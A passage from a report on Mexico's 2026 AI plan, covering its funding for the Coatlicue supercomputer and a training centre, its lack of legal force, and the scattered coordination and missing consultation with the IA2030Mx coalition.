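The plan's main aim is to reduce Mexico's dependence on foreign technology companies. Aristegui Noticias reports funding of about 6 billion pesos for a public supercomputer called Coatlicue and 7 million dollars for modernising a government data centre in Aguascalientes. The plan also covers a public training centre with 10,000 students in its first intake, and an "AI factory" in which 100 experts design software for public services. Its approach to computing is closer to the public investment that Ricaurte and colleagues wanted than to the private capital that ANIA's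 proposal relied on. But the plan still involves global technology companies, 14 of which partner with the training centre.

The plan has no legal force. Salazar considers it well structured and realistic, but points out that it is neither a law nor a presidential decree and contains no mechanism for putting it into practice. It could become the basis for future regulation, but Congress or the president would have to make it binding. An advantage over the 2020 agenda is that a federal agency wrote it and can carry out parts of it with its own staff and budget.

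In October a column in Hora Cero, *La Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026), announced that Mexico was publishing its "first" national AI strategy and criticized it for being late and promising too much. This strategy may be the April plan, which Aristegui Noticias also calls a national strategy, or a later document. The available evidence does not show which, so the strategy's issuer and legal force are also uncertain. Either way, it would not be the first, since the president's office launched one in 2018.

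Complaints about coordination continued after the new documents. In November, specialists told Zócalo (*México se rezaga en inteligencia artificial por falta de coordinación*, 2026) that the government's efforts were scattered and that the bills in Congress had not produced a coherent policy.

There is no evidence that the federal government consulted the coalition on any of these documents. Aristegui Noticias mentions neither IA2030Mx nor the 2020 agenda in its account of the principles and the plan. The nearest thing to federal recognition is the mislabelled line about the 2020 agenda in SECIHTI's slides, which attribute the information to a Google publication. *Sheinbaum llama al debate sobre impacto de la IA en el mundo* (Uribe, 2026) reported on 24 September, when the plan was five months old, that Sheinbaum had invited experts and citizens to join a debate on AI while opposing a ban.
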